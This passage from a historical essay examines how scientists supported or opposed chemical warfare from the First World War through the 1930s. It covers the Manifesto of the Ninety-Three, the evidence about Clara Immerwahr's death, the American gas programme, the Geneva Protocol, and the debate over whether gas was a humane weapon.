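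The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three denied that Germany was breaking international law in its conduct of the war, and insisted that the German army and the German people were "one and the same". Fritz Haber signed it, and within six months he was preparing the gas attack at Ypres.

British scholars replied in *The Times* on 21 October, and a German translation of their letter circulated widely in Germany. Scientists in France also published denunciations. Wilhelm Wien, a physicist who had signed the manifesto, proposed that German physics journals suppress citations to English papers, but his colleague Friedrich Paschen rejected the idea. According to MacLeod, scientists often recall the manifesto as the point after which their Allied and American colleagues saw no alternative to all-out war against Germany. This seems overstated for the Americans, whose country stayed neutral for another two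 and a half years. But the resentment outlasted the war. In July 1919 the Allies founded an International Research Council and barred Germany and its wartime allies from membership for ten years, according to an editorial note in Albert Einstein's correspondence from 1919.

In 1921 *The New York Times* reported that 60 of the manifesto's 76 surviving signatories felt some degree of regret, and that some said they had never seen the text before lending their names to it. Planck had gone further than most during the war, writing in a 1916 open letter to the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz that the manifesto had given a false idea of what its signatories felt. The sincerity of the regrets reported in 1921 is harder to judge, because German scientists by then wanted to return to international conferences, and those who said they had not read the manifesto did not have to explain why they had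 believed it.

### The Manifesto to the Europeans

Georg Friedrich Nicolai wrote a reply to the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three within about two weeks. He was a professor at the Charité hospital in Berlin, co-author of a standard textbook on electrocardiography and one of the empress's physicians. By his own account, he drafted the reply with Albert Einstein, who had moved to Berlin in 1914, and Wilhelm Foerster, a former director of the Berlin Observatory. Foerster, who was eighty-one, had just signed the original manifesto.

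*Manifesto to the Europeans* (1914), in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, opens by arguing that modern transport and industry were already pushing nations towards a common civilisation, which was why people felt the war's interruption so painfully. Nicolai and his two co-authors argued that scientists and artists should have been the first to defend their international ties. Instead they had spoken almost entirely in a warlike spirit, an attitude the manifesto called "unworthy" of what the world had so far understood by culture.

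They then appealed to national self-interest. If educated people everywhere adopted this mood, they wrote, it would endanger the survival of the very states everyone was fighting for. Technology had brought the countries of Europe as close together as the cities of ancient Greece, and Europe could exhaust itself in the same kind of fratricidal war. The war would probably have no victor, "only the vanquished". They therefore urged educated people in every country to use their influence to keep the peace terms from causing future wars.

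As a first step, the three proposed that "good Europeans" find each other and form a union that could speak for them. They did not explain how Europe should organise itself. They hoped to recruit people with "esteem and authority" among the educated. In the translation published in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, they end by asking readers to send in their signatures.

Nicolai's "Manifesto to the Europeans" was more cautious than the "Manifesto of the Ninety-Three", which it answered. It did not discuss who had started the war or what had happened in Belgium, and it did not ask anyone to refuse military service or war work. It also did not mention weapons, the subject of the Szilard petition thirty years later.

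Nicolai sent the appeal to a large number of professors, but the only person who joined the three was Otto Buek, a philosophy graduate of the University of Marburg who held no university post. That same month, more than 3,000 German university teachers signed a declaration in support of the army. The *Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* gives the lack of signatures as the reason the appeal was never published on its own. The plan depended on well-known names, and publishing with so few would have shown how isolated the four were. The text first appeared in 1917, in the introduction to Nicolai's book *The Biology of War*. The following year Nicolai told Einstein that without his involvement it would probably never have appeared.

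Nicolai's opposition to the war badly damaged his career. He worked in a military hospital, so he was subject to army discipline. He kept attacking the war in lectures and then in his book, and the army court-martialled him and reduced him in rank. In June 1918 he escaped to Denmark by aeroplane. After the war, opponents kept him from teaching again at the Charité, and in 1920 the university withdrew his permission to lecture. He emigrated to Argentina in 1922 and later became a professor of physiology in Santiago de Chile, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Georg Friedrich Nicolai (1874–1964)* (2010).

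The other signatories fared much better than Nicolai. Einstein was a Swiss citizen with a salaried research post and no military obligations, and Foerster was too old to serve. Nicolai also provoked the authorities far more with his book and lectures than with the appeal, which hardly anyone had seen.

The appeal had no visible effect on the war. MacLeod notes that the movement later won support from the Bund Neues Vaterland (New Fatherland League), which petitioned the German parliament in June 1915 against imperial expansion in Europe. Some writers have credited these efforts with inspiring the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s. This probably overstates the influence of a text that only four people signed, though Nicolai's prediction about the peace terms proved more accurate than what the ninety-three had written.

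### Einstein and Haber

Einstein was hostile to the war, and two weeks after it began he wrote that such times show "to what a miserable species of cattle we belong". Dave Webb quotes the remark in *Scientists and War 1916-2016*, an essay for the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility. In the late 1920s Einstein publicly supported absolute refusal of military service. He rejected the idea that better rules or weapons could make war humane, and said that it could only be abolished.

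Einstein was a friend of Haber's and had an office in Haber's institute during the war, so he must have known roughly what the chemists around him were doing. Yet Bretislav Friedrich and Jeremiah James, in the collection by Friedrich and colleagues, know of no record that he ever criticised Haber's war work, and they find this strange.

Einstein was the most famous pacifist in German science, but he directed his known wartime protests at the war in general and none at the weapons laboratory where he worked. He may have objected in conversation, which would have left no trace, and anyone writing letters in wartime Berlin had to think about the censor. He may also have kept quiet for the sake of his friendship with Haber. The two men remained on good terms, and Bunsen-Magazin's *Haber at 150* (2019) recounts that both acted as ambassadors for German science in Europe and America in the 1920s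 and early 1930s.

### What is known about Clara Immerwahr

Clara Immerwahr is now probably the best-known opponent of German gas warfare, but the evidence that she opposed it is weak. In the popular account, she was a pacifist and a gifted chemist who begged her husband to stop working on gas weapons, called his work a "perversion of science", and killed herself in protest after the gas attack at Ypres.

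The chemist Clara Immerwahr became the first woman to earn a doctorate at the University of Breslau in 1900. She published three papers on the chemistry of solutions but did no further research of her own after marrying Fritz Haber in 1901. She had no position at his institute in Dahlem, so she could not have refused an assignment or resigned. During the night of 1 May 1915, after a party at their house to celebrate the gas attack at Ypres and Haber's promotion, she shot herself in the garden with his army pistol. Haber left for the eastern front on 2 May.

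Bretislav Friedrich and Dieter Hoffmann review the surviving evidence in *Clara Immerwahr*, a chapter of the same collection. Very little of it dates from her lifetime or the days after her death, and none of that early evidence mentions gas as a motive.

- In April 1909 she wrote to Richard Abegg, who had supervised her doctorate, about her marriage: "What Fritz has gained during these last eight years, I have lost". The letter shows that she was deeply unhappy long before the war.
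- In January 1915 she answered a letter from Setsuro Tamaru, a Japanese chemist who had worked with Haber. Tamaru had called himself "a pacifist of sorts". She replied that she knew too little about foreign affairs to respond properly and that some of his views were one-sided. She also described the war as a burden that left people with no impulse except to help the country.
- On 5 May 1915 Edith Hahn, the wife of Otto Hahn, wrote to her husband that Haber was to blame, because he had treated his wife badly or at least with indifference.
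- On 6 May Lise Meitner wrote to Edith Hahn that Immerwahr had recently seemed agitated and had hinted that her marriage was unhappy. Meitner had also heard that Haber asked the army to let him postpone his departure and that the army refused, though she could not say whether this was true.

These documents make it hard to describe Immerwahr as an outspoken pacifist, but they do not rule out private objections to gas. She wrote to Tamaru three months before Ypres and knew a censor might open the letter. Edith Hahn was writing to a man serving with the gas troops, and she may have preferred not to raise the subject.

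The stories that do involve gas date from the 1950s, when Johannes Jaenicke, a former colleague of Haber's who was planning a biography, collected memories from people who had known the couple. James Franck told him that Haber's part in gas warfare had surely affected her suicide. Her cousin Hans Krassa recalled that shortly before her death she had visited his wife and spoken of the "gruesome effects" of gas, especially in the tests on animals. Adelheid Noack, a niece of her brother-in-law, dismissed as nonsense the stories that she had begged Haber to stop.

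Hermann Lütge, a mechanic at the institute, gave Jaenicke a different explanation. He said that Haber's wife had found Haber that night with Charlotte Nathan, who later became his second wife. Nathan denied having been at the party. Lütge's grandson complained in a biography (Verlag Lebensreise, 2021) that writers use this testimony to present a death caused by despair over gas as a drama of jealousy.

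Some recollections of Clara Haber leave it unclear whether she opposed her husband's work on gas weapons. Otto Lummitzsch, an officer with the gas troops, remembered her as a nervous woman who sharply opposed her husband's trips to the front with them. Friedrich and Hoffmann take this to mean that she worried about his safety, but Lummitzsch could equally have meant that she disliked what he was doing there. By contrast, the head of her son's school recalled that she came to tell him about the success at Ypres as soon as she had the news. However, he wrote this nineteen years later, in a letter of condolence to her son on Fritz Haber's death, when he had every reason to remember the family as united.

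Friedrich and Hoffmann trace the famous phrases to Morris Goran's 1967 book *The Story of Fritz Haber*. Goran gave no source for them, and they appear to be his own words. Gerit von Leitner's 1993 biography, which German newspapers reviewed warmly, presented Immerwahr as a campaigning pacifist. Von Leitner also claimed that servants had seen a farewell letter that was later destroyed, but Friedrich told an interviewer in UniCat's *What is the origin of the myth of Clara Immerwahr?* that no such letter exists. TU Freiberg's *A Woman Says No* and Webb's essay still repeat the "perversion" remark as fact.

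Friedrich works at the institute named after Haber, which might suggest bias, but Szöllösi-Janze had already reached much the same conclusion in her biography of Haber. She wrote that the record of Immerwahr's last months consists "chiefly of gaps". Krassa's story is specific and he had no obvious reason to invent it, so Immerwahr may well have been horrified by gas, but nobody has shown that this was why she died. Her unhappy marriage, the end of her career and the deaths of her friends Abegg and Otto Sackur are better documented. She was one of the first to reach the injured after the laboratory explosion in December 1914, and she saw Sackur die.

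### Refusals in Germany and Britain

Max Born's refusal was much clearer. He turned down gas work, which he found unacceptable, and developed aircraft radio instead. He seems to have suffered little for it, perhaps because he had not refused war work altogether. The army needed physicists for many things, so one who declined gas work could still be useful elsewhere. His refusal did not hold back the gas programme, which had no trouble finding other physicists, and there is no sign that he tried to persuade others to refuse.

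When Britain introduced conscription in 1916, Parliament allowed men to claim exemption on grounds of conscience, an option Germany did not offer. Several Quaker scientists claimed it, with widely varying results. The astronomer Arthur Eddington received an exemption on condition that he test Einstein's theory of gravity during the solar eclipse of 1919, and the expedition made him famous.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist at the Meteorological Office, registered as a conscientious objector and served with the Friends' Ambulance Unit from 1916 to 1919. Webb writes that Richardson's status as an objector later disqualified him from academic posts. He returned to the Meteorological Office and worked on forecasting the weather by solving equations for the movement of the air, a method that forecasters still use with computers. In 1920 the office became part of the Air Ministry, which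 ran the air force, and Richardson felt obliged to resign.

Richardson then discovered that designers of chemical weapons were interested in his research, which was relevant because gas clouds depended on the wind. He destroyed all his unpublished papers and turned to the mathematical study of the causes of war.

His case is unusual because he had never worked on a weapon and was trying to stop others from turning his research into one. Destroying the papers kept those results from the gas designers, but the work he had already published was still available to them, and other meteorologists lost whatever the papers contained. He gave up a career in the field he had helped to create.

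In both Britain and Germany, the authorities were less tolerant of scientists who campaigned publicly against the war than of those who quietly declined to serve. The most prominent British example was the mathematician and philosopher Bertrand Russell, who, like Nicolai, was punished for trying to change other people's minds. In 1916 a court fined him for a leaflet defending a conscientious objector, and Trinity College, Cambridge, dismissed him. In 1918 he was sentenced to six months in prison for his anti-war statements.

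### Staudinger and the Red Cross

Hermann Staudinger made the most direct criticism of gas by a German chemist. He had been a colleague of Haber's at Karlsruhe and was by then a professor in Zurich. The Science History Institute's *Hermann Staudinger* traces much of his political outlook to the socialist and pacifist views of his father, a philosopher. Because he lived in a neutral country, Staudinger could publish things that would have put a chemist in Berlin in serious trouble.

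In 1917, after the United States had entered the war, Staudinger published an article predicting from the countries' industrial strength that Germany would lose. Two years later he published figures that converted each country's coal into the mechanical work it could do. For 1912, he put Germany at 79.5 million horsepower, Britain at 97.7 million, France at 15.1 million and the United States at 179 million. The three Allies together had more than three and a half times as much as Germany. Generals could have checked his argument without sharing his father's pacifism. They fought on for more than a year before Germany lost, as he had predicted.

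The International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to the warring governments in February 1918. Its members wrote that scientific progress in aviation, ballistics and chemistry had made the suffering of war worse and spread it to whole populations. They called gas a "barbarous innovation" that science was making ever more deadly, and begged governments to put humanity before national interest. The armies took no notice, and Staudinger later wrote that the appeal had found no echo.

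Staudinger returned to the subject in *La technique moderne et la guerre*, a 1919 essay for the Red Cross's review. He argued that until recently nature had limited how much people could destroy. Saltpetre had been scarce in Napoleon's time, and the defenders of a medieval town could pour only as much boiling oil as they had. Poisons had been known for centuries but were too rare for any army to use on a large scale. The chemical industry had removed these limits and could now make poisons in almost any quantity, more cheaply than many dyes or medicines.

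He concluded that if even the weakest country could easily produce such weapons, no army could protect its territory by the old methods. A country that used them in its own defence would only spread death everywhere. Traditional military defence had therefore become an illusion, he argued, and the only solution was for nations to base their relations on trust instead of armaments. He asked the Red Cross to renew its warning.

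The essay has some weak points. Staudinger hardly discussed protection, although good masks had sharply reduced deaths from gas. His claim about weak countries also fits badly with the war, since France, which was not weak, needed about eleven months to answer German mustard gas. He suggested in a footnote that lung damage from gas at the front might have started the recent influenza epidemic, which was caused by a virus. His broader point has lasted better, that a chemist who invents a cheap weapon gives his own country an advantage only until others learn to make it. Haber had said much the same to Ludendorff in 1917.

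In a memorandum to Haber, Staudinger wrote that chemists had a duty to draw attention to the dangers of modern technology. According to TU Freiberg, Haber accused him of stabbing Germany in the back at the moment of its greatest need. The timing explains some of the anger, because in 1919 a German chemist was denouncing poison gas in French while the Allies were imposing peace terms on Germany and considering whom to prosecute. But Staudinger's essay did not single out Germany. He wrote that both armies had used mustard gas, and he blamed neither for starting the gas war. In a footnote to a later paper, *Rapport technique sur la guerre chimique*, he wrote that the French translation had given a different impression from the one he intended.

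Staudinger kept his chair in Zurich, so he risked far less than Nicolai had. However, the Science History Institute says his political views seriously affected his career, although he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1953. He did not shorten the gas war, and his essay appeared only after it was over. But unlike Born or Richardson, he published a technical case against gas, in a journal read by people who dealt with governments. In the 1920s, the Red Cross asked him for an expert report on chemical warfare.

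## Chemists for and against a ban on gas, 1917 to 1939

While Staudinger was writing against gas in neutral Zurich, American chemists were building a programme that by the end of the war made more poison gas than Germany, Britain and France together. Many of them wanted to keep it in peacetime. Their professional body, the American Chemical Society, opposed the 1925 treaty against gas warfare and did not change its position until 1970. Far fewer scientists campaigned against gas, and no organisation of comparable size supported them.

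### From mine safety to poison gas

The American gas programme began in a civilian agency, the Bureau of Mines. By February 1917 the United States was close to entering the war, and President Woodrow Wilson asked government agencies for support. Van H. Manning, the bureau's director, called a staff meeting, and an engineer named George S. Rice suggested using what they knew about toxic gases in mines. According to Distillations' *Chemical Warfare* (2015), the bureau had already spent several years developing masks with charcoal filters. Manning offered the bureau's help to the Military Committee of the National Research Council, which coordinated scientific work for the government. The historian Gerard Fitzgerald (2008) dates the offer to 8 February in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*.

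The offer concerned defence against gas. When the United States declared war on 6 April, the bureau took charge of the work, and Manning sent three chemists to different parts of the country to find help. Within two months, 118 chemists at 21 universities, three companies and three government agencies had volunteered. They started work in their own laboratories. Yale built a toxicology laboratory under the seats of its athletic field, and researchers at the University of Michigan studied the effects of mustard gas.

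The scattered projects were hard to manage, so the bureau accepted an offer of space from American University in Washington. In June the army and navy paid $175,000 to convert classrooms into laboratories, and the first chemists moved in before the carpenters and plumbers had finished. The bureau employed 277 civilians at the end of 1917 and more than a thousand scientists and technicians by the following summer.

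American gas research began with masks, because troops were about to sail for France. Fitzgerald describes how it then spread to offensive weapons, much as it had at Haber's institute. Meanwhile, the army was recruiting its first gas regiment, including thirty "fighting chemists". In one advertisement, it told applicants that "the time has gone by for any ethical discussion" about using gas.

The best-known product of the offensive work was lewisite, an arsenic compound that blisters the skin as mustard gas does. Winford Lee Lewis made it in his laboratory, and James Conant took charge of producing it in quantity. Conant, a chemist in his twenties, had already led the group that found an efficient way to make mustard gas. The war ended before American troops could use lewisite. Conant later became one of the scientific leaders of the atomic bomb programme. He wrote in his memoirs that he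 had never seen why attacking a man's lungs or skin was worse than tearing him open with a shell.

By 1918 the army wanted research, production and supply under one command. Manning resisted for as long as he could, arguing that civilian chemists worked best under civilian control. Wilson decided against him, and in June about 1,700 chemists moved to the army's new Chemical Warfare Service. Fitzgerald counts more than 1,900 people in the programme in July, including technicians. He calls the programme the largest government research effort in American history up to that time.

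Haber had planned his institute's move into the army himself, whereas Manning fought the transfer of his chemists. Manning objected to who would manage them but did not question whether they should be making poison gas. A chemist who had volunteered in April 1917 to help protect soldiers could, fourteen months later, be developing new poisons under army command without anyone having clearly asked him to agree to it.

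By the end of the war, ten American plants with more than 10,000 workers were producing over 140 tons of gas a day, according to Distillations' *A Strange and Formidable Weapon* (2014). Much of the gas never reached the front. In 1918, gas production at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, the main site, injured 925 people and killed four.

### The campaign to save the Chemical Warfare Service

After the armistice many Americans wanted to disarm, and critics regularly attacked the Chemical Warfare Service's weapons as cruel. In 1919 the general in charge met with some of his former officers, and they decided to launch a national publicity campaign. Amos Fries, who had organised the American gas troops in France and became head of the Service in 1920, warned in speeches and articles that disbanding it would be dangerous. The online history *U.S. Chemical Warfare Service* describes how he also enlisted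 the chemical industry and the American Chemical Society.

Charles Herty, a former president of the Society, defended gas warfare in a speech that Distillations quotes. "Contrary to general opinion," he said, "gas warfare has not proved inhumane." All weapons destroy, he argued, and nobody seriously proposed to outlaw guns or explosives. His last argument did not depend on gas being humane. The League of Nations had met without agreeing to abolish gas, he said, so countries were going to develop it and the United States needed the Service.

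The chemists also had interests of their own. At least 500 members of the Society had served in the wartime Service. American dye makers wanted tariffs against German competition, and a link with national defence helped their case. In 1916 William Beckers, a German-born manufacturer, asked Congress for such a tariff and told textile producers that dyes and explosives came from the same raw materials. Gas had advanced the work, status or business of most of the people who vouched for it as humane, though this does not prove that any of them were insincere.

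Congress made the Service a permanent part of the army in 1920. Fries then looked for peaceful uses for its research that would improve its reputation. His researchers tried to make paint that would keep barnacles off ships, tested tear gas on rats and boll weevils, and designed a device that released mustard gas when someone forced open a bank safe. In 1924 they treated President Calvin Coolidge's cold by sitting him in a chamber with a little chlorine. The historian Thomas Faith concludes that this self-promotion only partly succeeded, and that public scepticism about gas turned into support for a treaty.

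### What the Geneva Protocol banned

The American government was pressing for a ban while its Chemical Warfare Service was campaigning for gas. At a conference in Washington in the winter of 1921–1922, experts from the five main naval powers advised that governments could not prohibit or even supervise research into new gases. They thought the only practical limit was to forbid attacks on cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American delegation rejected this advice and proposed a complete ban on use. The Senate approved the resulting treaty in March 1922 with no votes against, but the treaty never came into force because France objected to its provisions on submarines.

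Lord Robert Cecil, one of the founders of the League of Nations, suggested asking scientists everywhere to publish whatever they discovered about poison gas. He reasoned that if every country had the same knowledge, none would gain much from using it. According to Jean Pascal Zanders in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a League commission asked the Committee on Intellectual Cooperation, a body of prominent scholars, in 1922 how to win scientists over. The committee replied that it could suggest no method, and the commission dropped the appeal. This was probably the better outcome, because publication would also have helped more countries make the weapons, and chemists working for an army were not free to publish anyway.

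A smaller League committee then asked scientists what a future gas war would be like. Four of the eight chemists it approached replied, as did all four bacteriologists. The committee reported in 1924 that nobody had worked out how to protect civilians, and that a country with a large chemical industry could prepare a surprise attack in secret. The League never officially released the report.

In May 1925 governments met in Geneva to discuss the arms trade. Theodore Burton, who led the American delegation, proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave gas only to those that could make their own. The delegates settled on a separate agreement banning the use of gas in war, and at Poland's suggestion they extended it to bacteriological weapons. They signed it on 17 June.

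The parties to the Geneva Protocol accepted a ban on the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar liquids, materials and devices, and extended the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare". They left a great deal open:

- States could still research, develop, produce and store these weapons, as the biologist Matthew Meselson (1969), in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, pointed out.
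- The parties bound themselves only "as between themselves". Zanders explains that they remained free to use gas against a state that had not joined, a colony or an insurgent group.
- A party could retaliate in kind. Britain, France and the Soviet Union said so expressly when they joined.
- The delegates provided for no inspections and no penalties.
- They did not make clear whether "other gases" included tear gas. Britain, France and several other countries said in 1930 that it did, but the American delegate was reluctant to agree.

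Like the Hague texts, the Protocol imposed no duty on scientists, so a chemist could go on designing gas weapons for a country that had ratified it.

### The American Chemical Society against the treaty

The Society's council adopted a resolution against the Protocol on 3 August 1925, less than seven weeks after the signing. The Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925), a cable from New York, reported that over a thousand members meeting in Los Angeles had called the ban a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States. They said it meant giving up "humane methods" for "the old butchery of attack". They also accused pacifists of undermining national defence, and complained that ratification would hinder scientific research for it. The Protocol did not restrict research, but they may have feared, with some reason, that Congress would not pay for research on a weapon it had promised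 not to use first.

Coolidge sent the Protocol to the Senate in January 1926. Early that year Edgar Fahs Smith, a chemist who had advised on gas at the Washington conference, visited Coolidge to argue against it. The Society lobbied every senator, telling them that "all history shows that any effective weapon available will be used". In November the secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, met the Society's representatives but failed to reach a compromise. The American Legion and other veterans' organisations also opposed ratification, as did the Association of Military Surgeons.

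But General John Pershing, the best-known soldier in the United States, supported a ban. Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, wrote to Senator William Borah in December 1926 that permitting gas in any form would open the way to poisoning whole populations. Hamilton Fish, a congressman who had helped to found the American Legion, said he could get ninety per cent of the members at any of its posts to vote for the treaty. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom's *Can We Outlaw Poison Gas?* (1927) quotes both men. Fish was guessing, but the leaders of veterans' groups and professional societies do not always speak for their members.

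When the Senate debated the Protocol that December, its supporters found they lacked the necessary two-thirds majority and withdrew it without a vote. The chemists' campaign clearly contributed to this, but a well-run campaign for the treaty might have beaten the opponents. Meselson notes that the administration had expected approval to be as easy as in 1922 and did almost nothing to prepare the case or rouse public support. In 1922 the Senate had voted seven weeks after the signing, but this time the opponents had almost eighteen months to organise.

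The Second World War went against the Society's claim that every effective weapon gets used. Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas, but none of them used it on the battlefield. Meselson thinks that fear of retaliation, public disgust and military doubts all played a part, and that the Protocol gave both sides a clear line to observe. Supporters of the Chemical Warfare Service could reply that retaliation requires a stockpile, so their preparations had helped to prevent the use of gas.

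President Harry Truman withdrew the Protocol from the Senate in 1947, and President Richard Nixon sent it back on 19 August 1970. The Society then changed sides. Its board voted for ratification on 13 September and its council on 15 September, according to a letter to the Senate from Alan Nixon (1973), then the Society's president. The resolution stated that it superseded the "contrary resolution" of 1925 but contained no explanation of why the earlier chemists had been wrong.

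The chemists had followed the president's lead in 1970, but in 1973 they went further than he did. The administration said that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam. The Society's board, with one dissenting vote, called for ratification without that exception. Charles Price (1974), a former president of the Society, urged the same course to Senator Jacob Javits, whom he chose partly because Javits had once served with the army's chemical corps.

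The Society got only part of what it wanted. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously on 16 December 1974, and President Gerald Ford ratified it on 22 January 1975, almost fifty years after the Society first opposed it. The U.S. Department of State's history of the Geneva Protocol records that Ford kept the narrower reading but gave up the first use of herbicides and tear gas in war as a matter of policy, with some exceptions.

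### The humane-weapon argument

According to the humane-weapon argument, a new weapon reduces suffering because it kills fewer of those it hits or shortens the war. Herty made this argument for gas, and Benedict Crowell, the assistant secretary of war who had overseen American munitions, supported it with casualty figures. Gas had caused 20 to 30 per cent of American battle casualties, but only 3 to 4 per cent of the gas casualties among troops with masks had died.

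The fullest defence of chemical warfare came from Britain, in J. B. S. Haldane's *Callinicus* (1925). Haldane, the son of the physiologist John Scott Haldane, was a Cambridge biochemist who had fought in the trenches. He warned readers at the start that a chemist could hardly be impartial about chemistry, and later admitted that people like him would become important if gas warfare returned. The Spectator's *Chemical Warfare* (1925) called the book gruesome.

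Haldane's argument relied mainly on mustard gas. He wrote that it had caused 150,000 British casualties, of whom fewer than 4,000 died and about 700 became permanently unfit. He put the death rate at one in forty, compared with one in three for shells. He had been wounded, buried alive and, in peacetime experiments, gassed until he lost consciousness, and he said the pain of the other experiences was negligible compared with that of a septic shell wound. His best example was a German attack in the Argonne in 1915, when tear gas temporarily blinded a French force and the Germans captured about 2,400 men, nearly all unwounded.

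Haldane blamed the public's horror of gas on wartime propaganda about the first chlorine attacks, and soldiers' horror on professional habit. He compared officers who objected to gas with the Chevalier Bayard, a French knight who treated captured knights and bowmen with great courtesy but had musketeers put to death. He expected more wars whatever pacifists did, so he wanted them to be shorter and less deadly, and he thought mustard gas would help. He also wanted the government to consider providing gas masks for Londoners and teaching schoolchildren to use them.

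According to EBSCO's account of the debate, opponents of the Protocol commonly said that 25 per cent of soldiers hit by artillery shells died, against 3 per cent of gas casualties. These basic figures are fairly sound. Estimates for shells and other weapons ranged up to 40 per cent, and even by the lowest estimate, gas was much less likely than these weapons to kill a man it injured. It is harder to conclude from this that gas is humane.

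The low death rate is for soldiers who had masks and knew how to use them. According to Haldane's own figures, the early gas clouds caused at least 20,000 casualties among British troops with little or no protection, and at least a quarter of them died. The death rate later fell partly because of masks and partly because of the switch to mustard gas, which disables far more people than it kills. The rate among trained and equipped soldiers is therefore poor evidence of what gas would do to anyone else.

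Counting deaths also leaves out much of the suffering. Haldane described arsenic smokes that caused such pain and misery that some soldiers had to be kept from killing themselves, and he counted it in the smokes' favour that most victims recovered within two days. In *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, the historian Simon Jones describes Sawyer Spence, a British sergeant who lay in a contaminated shell hole in August 1918. Spence felt nothing at first, but by the time he reached a hospital in Nottingham twelve days later, one whole side of his back and legs was septic. He would appear in Haldane's statistics as one of the thirty-nine in forty who survived. Haldane also dismissed the fear that mustard gas would cause cancer, but seven years was too short for the cancers to appear.

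Gas could have saved lives only if armies had used it instead of shells, but they used both together, often with the gas making the shells more effective. Meselson found the same pattern in Vietnam. American officials defended tear gas as a way to spare civilians when enemy soldiers hid among them, but troops mostly used it to drive the enemy out of cover and into the fire of ordinary weapons.

Haldane was also too confident about future gases. He thought chemists already knew most of the simple compounds that could form a poisonous vapour, and that charcoal masks would stop most of the rest. Eleven years later a German chemist found the first nerve agent. Meselson describes such agents as several hundred times more poisonous than the gases of the First World War, and deadly through the skin as well as the lungs.

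The objection that best fits later events came from the Women's International League in 1927. In a leaflet, the League conceded that being gassed was not necessarily worse than being shot, but argued that gas was less humane because armies would use it "against vastly greater numbers and those the most helpless". Senator David Reed had inadvertently supported this point in the 1926 debate when he asked whether, in a war with some Central American country, it would not be "more merciful" to disable the enemy with gas than to blow them "all over their cactus plants". He described these enemies as peasants who scarcely knew what the war was about, and such people would not have had masks.

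Spain used gas against colonial rebels in the Rif, in northern Morocco, until 1927, even as its delegates in Geneva were discussing a ban. WordDisk's *1925 Geneva Protocol* explains that this did not breach the Protocol because Spain was acting against its own subjects. A simpler reason is that the Protocol came into force only in February 1928, and Spain did not ratify it until 1929.

Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol in April 1928, and Ethiopia joined on 7 October 1935, a few days after the Italian invasion began, so its ban on gas applied between them. Italian aircraft then sprayed mustard gas on soldiers and civilians in Ethiopia. Many were barefoot and nearly all lacked masks, and those with the least protection suffered the most. Haldane had written that gas would favour advanced countries because it demanded perfect respirators and strict discipline in wearing them.

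### Gertrud Woker's campaign

Gertrud Woker headed a laboratory of biological chemistry at the University of Bern. In April 1924 she and Naima Sahlbom, a Swedish chemist, were guests of the American Chemical Society at its meeting in Washington, and the visit included a demonstration at Edgewood Arsenal. Woker described the demonstration in a pamphlet, *The Next War, a War of Poison Gas*. Aircraft and a tank covered the ground with smoke, and soldiers attacked trenches with gas and burning phosphorus. The wind then changed and blew tear gas over the visitors, including many of the American chemists.

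What she saw persuaded her to campaign. That year, at a congress of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom in Washington, she and Sahlbom helped set up a committee against scientific warfare, which tried to inform the public and win over prominent scientists. The League's branches distributed Woker's pamphlet in German, English and French. In January 1929 Sahlbom chaired an international conference in Frankfurt on modern methods of war. At the conference, Woker used her own research to dispute the claim that gas was the most humane way to fight, according to the Manawatu Times (1929). A press report headed *Crime Against Humanity* quotes a Professor Lewin of Berlin condemning gas as cowardly. The French physicist Paul Langevin wrote a declaration that year for other scientists to sign.

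Woker mainly argued that aircraft had changed who would suffer from gas. In the next war, she wrote, bombers would attack industrial centres and then whole populations, whose only crime was being born on the wrong side of a border. She also warned that dye factories already had the equipment to make poison, so a country could prepare for gas warfare without anyone noticing. The League of Nations' experts had expressed much the same fear.

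Her forecasts were much less reliable. She claimed that gases had become a hundred times deadlier since the war, and repeated a journalist's statement that twelve large bombs of lewisite could kill everything in a city the size of Chicago or Berlin. She also thought a dye factory could switch to poison gas in a few hours, though France's slow response to mustard gas hardly supports this.

Haldane had already disputed predictions of this kind. He found that somebody had misplaced a decimal point in one calculation about London and given ten aircraft the power of ten thousand. He compared an air raid with the German bombardment near Cambrai in March 1918, when 150,000 mustard gas shells fell on an area the size of central London, causing 4,500 casualties and about fifty deaths. Even if gas caused ten times as many casualties in London, he argued, the same weight of explosive would do more harm,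 killing tens of thousands and leaving hardly a house untouched. The bombing of cities in the Second World War showed that he was right to fear explosives and fire more than gas. But his comparison assumed that Londoners had gas masks, which they did not in 1925.

Woker was right that gas endangered people without protection, but she exaggerated the scale of the danger, which made her arguments easy for the defenders of gas to attack. The effect of her campaign is hard to judge. By 1939 every major European power had ratified the Protocol, but governments had their own reasons to do so, and the United States and Japan were the only great powers that had not ratified it. Woker kept her laboratory, and the university gave her the title of professor in 1933. It had turned her down by a tied vote in 1916, before she began to campaign against gas.

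### The Cambridge Scientists' Anti-War Group

By the 1930s, British scientists who opposed war were worried mainly about bombing. Researchers at Cambridge formed the Cambridge Scientists' Anti-War Group in 1932. The group was left-wing, and its members included the physicist J. D. Bernal and the biologists Joseph Needham and C. H. Waddington. The government was advising families to prepare for gas attacks by sealing a room at home, and the group decided to test whether this would work.

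In 1937 members of the Cambridge Scientists' Anti-War Group sealed John Fremlin's room at Trinity College and measured how quickly gas leaked into it. They published the work that year in *The Protection of the Public from Aerial Attack*, a book for general readers, and argued that the official precautions were inadequate. This was protective research with no military customer, but it was also political, because if families could not protect themselves from gas, the government would have to build better protection or prevent the war.

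Charles Foulkes, a retired general who had commanded Britain's gas troops, wrote a predictably hostile review of the book in *Nature*. Haldane's doubts about its method are harder to dismiss, because he had moved to the left himself and was also attacking the government's air-raid precautions. But he also had an earlier opinion to defend, since he had written in *Callinicus* that a closed upstairs room without a lighted fire would be nearly gas-proof.

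The experiment usefully showed that a sealed room was not gas-proof, but it could not show how many people would die in one. Gas inside a leaky room builds up gradually towards the concentration outside, so the danger depends on how dense the cloud is and how long it stays, as well as on the leak. A room that would be deadly after several hours might be quite safe if the wind cleared the street in ten minutes. The group could measure the leak in Cambridge, but it had to assume the cloud's density and duration.

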